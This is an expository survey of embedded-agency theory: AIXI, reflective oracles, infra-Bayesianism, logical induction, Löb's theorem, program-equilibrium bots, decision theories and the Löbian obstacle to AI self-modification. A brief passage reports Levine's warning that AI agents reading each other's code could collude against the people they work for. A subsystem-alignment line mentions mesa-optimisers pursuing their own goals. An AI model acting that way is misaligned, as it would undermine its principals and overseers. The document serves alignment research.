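Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its history. A 20-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left door and nothing for the right. A 22-bit program gives 3 for the right door and nothing for the left. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left door and 0.6 for the right, and AIXI goes left.

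*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that another agent may get more reward than AIXI in a particular environment, but none gets more on average over all computable environments weighted in this way. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that this is nearly true by definition, since AIXI is the agent that maximises that average.

No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general procedure can identify them all, so nobody can add up the weights exactly. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theorist can learn from a model that nobody could run. They object that AIXI is bigger than any environment it considers, while an agent inside its world faces problems that even a good approximation to AIXI wouldn't solve.

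Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't believe the game is simulating him. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program that takes in actions and sends back observations and rewards. The environment can't alter how AIXI chooses in any of these programs. Suppose AIXI ran on a computer and controlled a robot that could cut the computer's power cable. AIXI could consider a program in which the rewards stop once the robot cuts the cable. But its formula would still assume that it chooses the best action at every later step, so it can't represent the fact that it would stop choosing.

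### Four problems for an agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* contrasts the video game player with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant group the resulting difficulties into four overlapping problems.

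The problem of *decision theory* is how to compare actions when the agent will take only one. Suppose Emmy is a program that can take $5 or $10 and knows her own source code. She searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the $5 if she finds a proof that it yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If she found a proof of P, she would take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and Emmy can prove this about herself. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. Given enough time, Emmy therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

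The problem of *embedded world-models* is how a small agent can model a large world that includes it. *Robust delegation* is the problem of how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor or its own more intelligent later self. *Subsystem alignment* is the problem of searching for solutions without creating parts that pursue goals of their own, as a mesa-optimiser might.

### What Bayesian learning assumes

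Modelling the world is a problem for an agent that is part of it because most guarantees about Bayesian learning require *realisability*, the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability.

A Bayesian predictor has a useful guarantee even when none of its hypotheses is true. If it starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of 1/1,000, its total loss will exceed that hypothesis's total loss by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This holds however long the sequence is and whatever produces it. AIXI's predictions are therefore almost as good in total as those of any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world.

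Other guarantees fail when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true one. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, a 40% chance of heads and a 60% chance. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. The agent is then practically certain of a false hypothesis. Later the lead will change sides and the agent will become just as certain of the other hypothesis, and this will keep happening forever. *Embedded Agency* adds that estimates of latent variables and of causes can also go wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realisability.

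An agent inside its world can rarely satisfy that assumption. An exact hypothesis about the world would have to describe the agent's own computer, including the part that stores the hypothesis. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a related reason on AXRP. An agent has to do calculations with all of its hypotheses, so it is computationally more complex than any of them and can't be one of them. (An agent might also know the exact laws of physics and be unable to work out what follows from them, which is a matter of logical uncertainty.)

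### Agents that predict each other

Realisability is even harder to satisfy when the environment contains other agents. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among the first AIXI's hypotheses.

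Game theorists say that players' beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if each player assigns some probability to what the others will really do. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem of finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who expect the others to choose from it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small class that works for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using a strategy from this class cooperates until a chosen round, or until somebody defects, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to stop cooperating at round 10 does best to stop at round 9, which is also a strategy in the class.

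Larger classes are harder. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, each simulates a player who is simulating them, and neither program finishes. More generally, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) states that a strategy that learns to do well against everything in a class may not belong to the class.

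### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can settle. Normally, a machine with an oracle still can't settle such questions about machines that use the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this limit in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. A machine can ask a reflective oracle whether a given machine, possibly one that uses the same oracle, will output 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

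The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, since the machine would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and at exactly 50% the oracle may answer at random. Two players of matching pennies who consult the oracle about each other can likewise each show heads half the time. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

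Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), considered an AIXI-like agent whose hypotheses are all the environments that machines with such an oracle can compute. They proved that a machine with the same oracle can compute the agent. Agents of this kind can therefore have true hypotheses about each other. Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where the players know the game. They also considered agents that don't know the game. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, for any margin of error, the probability that the agent's strategy is within that margin of a best reply tends to 1.

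The main drawback of reflective oracles is that they require unlimited computing power. Some are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close any given approximation is. The agents must also share one oracle, which settles in advance how they will coordinate. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road could both keep left or both keep right. A shared oracle would determine which they do, but real drivers have to rely on something else. Wyeth and colleagues call their result a general solution to the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open, because they want a class that is natural as well as general. They seem to disagree largely about whether a class defined by a shared oracle is natural.

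### A rule for half of the bits

Kosoy's own approach allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In an example she gave on AXRP, the world is an endless sequence of bits. Every odd-numbered bit is 0, but the even-numbered bits may follow no pattern that any computer could reproduce.

Suppose a Bayesian considers two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. In the first, the odd bits are 0 and the even bits are 1, and in the second, every bit is a fair coin flip. The first even bit that is 0 refutes the first hypothesis, and the Bayesian then gives every later odd bit a 50% chance of being 1. A third hypothesis, with odd bits of 0 and coin flips for the even bits, would fix this case. But it works by making a harmless guess about the even bits, and Kosoy objects that a Bayesian always has to guess. In her words, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational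 complexity".

Even a prior over all programs doesn't always help. *Solomonoff induction* predicts sequences using weights like those in AIXI's formula. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that it can fail on a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose misleading odd bits, and the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the even bits are repeats.

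Wyeth and Hutter applied this result to *joint AIXI*, a partly embedded version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. They prove that if the environment just copies each action back to the agent, certain sequences of actions would prevent joint AIXI from learning this reliably. But an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. The failure arises partly because the probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1, since some programs never output one. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

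*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle does learn such rules. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that gives every odd bit a 100% chance of being 0 and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the even bits. This hypothesis may not be in the prior of ordinary Solomonoff induction, which contains only hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A program can approximate the predictor's probabilities for whole sequences this way, but the predictor's forecasts for the next bit are ratios of those probabilities, and in general a program can approximate them only without knowing whether its estimates are too high or too low. With a reflective oracle, the hypothesis is in the prior, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a fixed number of bits. The two agree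 about every even bit, so all of the extra loss comes from odd bits. The predictor loses at least 0.152 bits each time it gives an odd bit at least a 10% chance of being 1. If the fixed number is 100, this can happen at most 657 times in the endless sequence, no matter what the even bits are.

Kusum also covers rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with a probability between 30% and 45%". If the rule holds, the predictor's forecasts converge to the range.

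This weakens Kosoy's argument, since it shows that a Bayesian with the right prior can learn about part of the world without modelling the rest. But the predictor needs a reflective oracle and only observes, whereas an agent also has to judge actions it hasn't tried.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy developed her alternative, *infra-Bayesianism*, with Alex Appel. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, it grew out of her learning-theoretic agenda for alignment. Kosoy and Pathak describe alignment as a learning problem in which AIs and their users are among many agents sharing a world, and the AIs try to act for their users despite knowing only part of the world and of the users' goals. The agenda seeks provable guarantees about such learners, and these guarantees would be of little use if they required a true and complete hypothesis.

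In infra-Bayesianism, the simplest kind of hypothesis is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. For the sequence of bits, this could be the set of all distributions in which the odd bits are certain to be 0. The values of the even bits can't refute this hypothesis. The agent has a prior over many such sets, and if the true environment belongs to one of them, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

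The agent picks the option whose worst-case expected utility over the set is highest. If it can bet $1 at even odds on any bit, it will bet that the odd-numbered bits are 0, because it wins under every distribution in the set. It will decline to bet on the even-numbered bits, because some distributions in the set would make it lose. For an event whose probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.45 across the set, it will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and will sell such a ticket for 45 cents or more. At prices in between, it won't trade.

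This rule breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Suppose an event's probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't are each worth 30 cents in the worst case. But choosing between the two tickets by flipping a fair coin is worth 50 cents, whatever the event's probability is.

Learning from evidence is also more complicated. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa, gives an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Beforehand, the plan with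 the better worst case is to say "tails" every time, which has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side correctly has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25.

If the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what happens next, either word could earn it 0, so it has no reason to stick to the better plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember how much it would have expected to earn in each environment if the coin had landed tails. Kosoy and Appel therefore add to each distribution a number for this amount and a scale factor for how well the distribution predicted the evidence.

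Worst-case reasoning also helps when the environment predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box containing $1,000. Diffractor and Vanessa would represent this with one environment for each prediction, and add a rule that the agent gets infinite reward if it acts against the prediction. The worst case is then always the environment where the prediction is correct. Taking only the closed box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box. The full version needs further mathematical fixes.

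### Regret bounds

An infra-Bayesian agent's regret is the difference between what it earns over *T* rounds and *T* times the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but describing people's behaviour requires a set of distributions, partly because people may react to what the robot did earlier.

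They prove that in two families of problems, regret over *T* rounds grows roughly like √*T*. For one of these, the previous best bound grew like *T*^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the new bound lowers the limit on average regret per round from 0.01 to 0.001 over a million rounds.

Their algorithm is too slow for practical use. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published a fast one for a narrower problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks a point in a ball and sees an outcome in another ball. The agent knows only that the average outcome obeys some unknown linear equations. The regret again grows roughly like √*T*. GPT-6 Astra found this bound, which improves on the researchers' own bound of *T*^(2/3). Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make it NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists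 for the changed problem.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that these agents do better by the standard they are designed to meet. That standard can be low. If the household robot's only true hypothesis about people is that they might do anything, its worst case may be terrible whatever it does, so it can achieve almost nothing and still have no regret. A narrower true hypothesis raises the standard. If the robot has the hypothesis that people keep off the stairs while it is carrying something, and this is true, low regret requires it to earn at least the reward that the hypothesis guarantees. Someone therefore has to supply hypotheses loose enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful.

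Appel and Kosoy have good reason not to set a higher standard. In some problems of this kind, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### Agents that the world can overwrite

Reflective AIXI and the agents these regret bounds cover still receive observations and send actions through fixed channels, so neither repair explains how an agent could represent its own destruction. Kosoy hopes to apply infra-Bayesianism to this part of embedded agency too. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, but think it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat improvements to itself.

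Other researchers put the agent inside the computation from the start. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, and describes the agent's capabilities using the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour. In the most extreme model that Orseau and Ring proposed in 2012, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The environment can destroy the agent by overwriting those bits. But *Embedded Agency* objects that Orseau and Ring define the agent's intelligence through a designer who looks at the universe from outside and decides which agent to put in it. Wyeth and Hutter add that the model assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

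## How can a mind reason about what it has not yet worked out?

An agent that is smaller than its world also has limited time to think, so it can know every line of a program without knowing what the program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm we know but whose output we can't predict. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we could find out just by thinking for longer. Doubt about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which standard probability theory does not allow for.

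The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Given the axioms of arithmetic, any statement implies this, including "1 + 1 = 2", so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, they must give that claim a probability of 0. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would give it a probability of 10%, which breaks the laws in either case.

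The usual defence of those rules, the Dutch book argument, sets too high a standard here. Anybody who has calculated the digit can win money without risk from someone who hasn't, so only a bettor who knew all of mathematics would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no *fast* betting strategy can exploit the probabilities forever.

### Prices for sentences

The reasoner runs a market in sentences of a formal language. Each day it sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in these sentences, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

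A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy every day and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the sentences proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

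A trader can profit without understanding the sentences. If A costs 30 cents and "not A" costs 40, it can buy one share of each for 70 cents, and one of them must pay $1. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60 and earn 20 cents on every swing, so each sentence's price must eventually settle. A trader could also buy "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" whenever it cost 5 cents. If no fast method predicts the digits better than chance, one share in ten pays out, and the trader earns an average of 5 cents a share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents as *n* grows.

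Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one. They begin with a single trader, whose strategy specifies how much it would buy or sell at any prices. The market searches for prices that leave this trader nothing to gain. If the trader would buy a share below 80 cents and sell above 80, the market sets the price at 80 and the trader does nothing. If it would buy at any price, the market sets the price at $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once, as long as the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. A brute-force search finds these prices approximately, so that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* and less than $1 over all time.

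*Logical Induction* combines all the polynomial-time traders into one firm. For each trader *k* and each budget of *b* = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, the firm includes a copy of the trader whose trades are scaled down so that it can't lose more than *b* dollars, and gives that copy a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm's losses then never exceed $2. If trader 3 could make unlimited profits on a budget of $5, the firm would receive 1/256 of them, which is also unlimited. But the market sets its prices so that the firm gains less than $1, so no trader in the firm can exploit the market.

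### What the criterion guarantees

This condition implies that, in the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. If a fast program can list one theorem a day, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to have found by then. The condition also implies that the reasoner comes to trust its later self. Supposing that a sentence's price will later exceed 95 cents, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95%.

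Sentences about the market's own prices don't cause a contradiction. Consider "the price of this sentence on day *n* will be below 80 cents". A price clearly below 80 cents would make the sentence true and its share underpriced, while a price above 80 would make the sentence false and the share worthless. Over a series of such sentences, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can tell which side it will fall on. Requiring orders to change continuously with the price prevents the contradiction, as random answers do for a reflective oracle.

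Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal", and nobody can calculate how long to wait for a good answer. If we could calculate when the price of any provable sentence would come within a given margin of $1, we could tell whether any sentence was provable by watching its price. No program can do that in general.

The criterion is also weak because it forbids only unlimited profit. A market that set absurd prices for its first million days would lose only a finite amount and still qualify, so the theorems guarantee nothing about the 87,653rd digit on any particular day. A logical inductor also can't direct its effort towards a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which resembles successful methods for combining the advice of many predictors. They suggest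 that a market with a few very fast traders might work well in some narrow field, but leave the experiment to future work.

### Löb's theorem

An agent's next action is also something it hasn't worked out yet. If the agent is a deterministic program that can read its own code, its action is as much a mathematical fact as a digit of pi. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 complicates reasoning about such facts.

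Write □P for "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic", the standard axioms for whole numbers. Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The statement □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true". We might expect a trustworthy system to prove this about every sentence. Löb's theorem implies that it can do so only for sentences it can prove anyway. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent, and we get Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. (The theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that relies on the same proofs, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle.)

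The proof uses a sentence S, constructed by Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S had a proof, the system could verify that proof, combine this fact with S and so prove P. Thus □S implies □P. We have assumed that □P implies P, so □S implies P. This is equivalent to S, so we have proved S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

Löb's theorem explains Emmy's odd choice in *Embedded Agency*. She takes the $5 if she finds a proof that it yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If she found a proof of P, she would take the $5, which would make P true. That reasoning uses only her code and the rules of the game, so her proof system can reproduce it and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof, and she finds it and takes the $5 if her search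 is long enough.

Her proof system correctly proved P, which is true because she never takes the $10. The mistake was to treat a true "if" statement as information about what would happen if she acted differently. More computing time won't help her, since it only makes the proof easier to find.

Emmy can still be misled even if her program does not favour the $5. Her designers could have her look for any proof about what the two choices yield, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one she finds. In a simple world she then takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each choice yields what it appears to. But in a world that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the misleading proof can be the shortest.

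Many people suggest that a real agent is never certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that always turns left. It believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do other disastrous things too. So it expects turning right to go badly, and this may be the only reason it always turns left. The designers could make the agent sometimes pick at random, so that it learns what each action leads to. Taking the $5 at random in 1% of rounds would cost Emmy an average of only 5 cents a round, but random experiments aren't acceptable when one option is to shut down a hospital's power.

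### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also produce a good result. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine describes what can happen when the players are programs that read each other's code and then play one round.

A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This protects it from exploitation, but even an extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. FairBot, which Barász, Christiano and colleagues analysed, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. To see why, let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each program will find a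 proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself, which makes P true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P.

No opponent can exploit FairBot if arithmetic proves only true things about programs, because FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate too. The proof that two FairBots cooperate also works when they are written in different programming languages. Real programs can't search forever, but later researchers found a version of the theorem for searches of limited length and checked such cooperation proofs by computer.

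Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. Suppose two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect. They sound more trusting than FairBot, but they defect against each other. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the same argument such a proof exists. In each of these cases, the theorem brings about whatever the program is trying to prove. That works well for FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate, but badly for Emmy, who was designed to look for reasons to take the $5.

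Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could use that ability to collude against the people they work for. In practice, an agent may have to act before it has proved whether its opponent will cooperate. Levine suggests that it could then use a logical inductor's price for "my opponent will cooperate" as its degree of confidence.

### What would have happened otherwise

Emmy needs an account of "what would happen if I took the $10" that is more than a true "if" statement. We have a good account for ordinary events. To ask what would happen if a sprinkler had been on, we change the sprinkler in our model, update everything it affects and leave the rest alone. This is harder to do with a deterministic program's output, because the output follows logically from the code. Asking what would happen if Emmy's code had a different output is like asking what would happen if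 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Anything follows from a contradiction, so we could prove both that she would get nothing and that she would get a million dollars.

Mathematicians regularly reason from impossible suppositions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After Andrew Wiles's proof, the formally correct answer was that 1 = 2 would follow too. The earlier answer is clearly better, but nobody has a definition that reliably gives answers like it. A logical inductor has to give real weight to both possibilities until a proof is found, so the probabilities it assigns to what each would imply may well be reasonable. But no theorem guarantees this, and the probability it assigns to a refuted sentence tends to zero.

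### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, try to give such an agent a rule for choosing. They use Newcomb's problem with the same $1 million and $1,000 prizes as before, but their predictor is right only 99% of the time.

An *evidential* decision theorist asks which choice would be the best news. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. A *causal* decision theorist points out that the predictor has already left, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes, and nearly always find the closed one empty.

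Evidential reasoning does badly in other cases. In one thought experiment, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Refusing to smoke would be evidence that the lesion is absent, so an evidential decision theorist refuses, even though refusing doesn't lower the risk of cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent that takes only the closed box and also smokes. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor has worked out what that function does, so a different output would have meant a different prediction. The lesion hasn't worked out anything, so a different output would leave it as it was. In symbols, if V is the utility, P the agent's probabilities and G a graph of what depends on what, a causal decision theorist picks the action *a* that maximises

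E( V | do(Act = a) ),

while a functional decision theorist picks the one that maximises

E( V | do(FDT(P, G) = a) ).

The operator "do" sets one variable and updates only the variables that depend on it. A causal decision theorist sets the physical act, while a functional decision theorist sets the output of the decision function everywhere that function is computed.

This works if someone supplies the graph. If the graph shows Emmy's winnings depending on her function's output in the obvious way, she takes the $10. But drawing that arrow already answers the question of what would happen if she took it. Judea Pearl and others have shown how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve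 it.

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, and then follows it whatever it observes. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks the agent for $100, and after heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land tails.

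If the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent needs a prior from before it had calculated the digit. *Embedded Agency* lists how much arithmetic that prior should include as an open problem. If the prior includes none, the agent can't evaluate its policies, and if it includes the digit, the agent won't pay.

### The bomb and the blackmailer

Academic philosophers have mostly rejected functional decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) explains why he criticised the paper when he refereed it for a journal, which turned it down. He finds some of the theory's advice insane. For example, a functional decision theorist would refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, because blackmailers tend to leave people who won't pay alone. Schwarz replies that the blackmail has already happened, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

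William MacAskill gives a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box even though you will burn to death, because if you were going to choose it, she would almost certainly have foreseen that and not put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell people to take the better option when they know exactly what each one will bring.

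In comments on the critique, Abram Demski defended updateless decision theory as the more concrete version of the idea and argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it. If the predictor's simulation of you also sees a bomb, the policy of always going left kills you once in 10²⁴ cases and saves $100 in all the others. By that reckoning, it is the better policy unless you would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning. Another commenter noted that if the simulation sees no bomb, an updateless agent who does see one can conclude that the predictor has erred and will take the right-hand box.

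Demski's reply shows that the advice is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that a person looking at a bomb should ignore what would have happened in other cases. Schwarz makes a similar point about the claim that functional decision theorists end up richer. This is true if we count how rarely anyone blackmails them, but not if we compare only people who are already facing a blackmailer. He adds that a designer could get much the same benefits by building a causal decision theorist that cares about others and is too proud to give in to threats.

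The objections to the theory's foundations seem stronger to me than the bomb does.

MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't run anything like your algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, the predictor could do better than chance by asking where you were from. That looks like a mere correlation, as with the lesion, so a functional decision theorist would presumably take both boxes. Yet the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer might be computing something different, or its makers might just write positive numbers that way. Until someone defines the dependence, he writes, the theory is "a promissory note" rather than a new decision theory.

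Schwarz makes a more technical version of this objection. If an agent is certain of basic arithmetic but supposes that its function has an output it doesn't have, its probabilities are incoherent, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is at least possible. This may work for people, who don't know their own algorithms, but it is less help to Emmy, who can read her code and prove which kind of agent she is.

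Demski accepted much of this. He said the theory was vague partly by design, because it was meant to cover several related proposals, and that the same difficulty arises for rival theories once the agent is a program. For example, an evidential decision theorist who can prove that she won't take the $10 can't calculate the expected value of taking it, because she would have to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero.

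*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as stuck because each side holds to its intuitions, and proposes reading these theories as theories about which commitments to make. This reading removes much of the conflict, because MacAskill and Schwarz both allow that being the sort of agent who refuses blackmail can be beneficial. It also suits engineers, who choose a program before it meets any predictor and can compare two programs without supposing anything impossible. But when an AI system has to choose its own commitments, its code already determines which one it will make, so to consider the others it must suppose something false about that code, as Emmy did when she considered the $10.

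## How can one agent trust another, or accept its correction?

An AI system that writes programs can also write its own successor. Whatever people have established about the first system is then of little use unless it also holds for the successor, so we would like the first system to check the successor before starting it. It can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because a smarter successor is built to find actions its builder couldn't.

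### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only if it has proved, in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory. The agent can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, there is a proof that *b* achieves the goal. To approve the successor, it has to get from "there is a proof that *b* achieves the goal" to "*b* achieves the goal" for every possible *b*, because it doesn't know which one the successor will pick. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove this step only for actions that it can already prove achieve the goal. The agent would have to find all those proofs itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

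The parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₁₀₀. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the last agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although we would expect successors to improve.

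Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found workarounds, such as letting an unspecified number stand for the remaining levels of trust, but considered none of them a full solution. Probabilistic reasoning helps more, because a logical inductor comes to trust its later probabilities without proving them right, which avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. But that result is about beliefs in the long run, and a parent agent also has to judge how its successor will act on them.

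No existing AI system requires a proof before it helps to build another, and mathematicians trust their colleagues without proving that set theory is consistent. So the obstacle rules out one very strict standard of trust but doesn't establish which weaker standard would be good enough.

### Tiling

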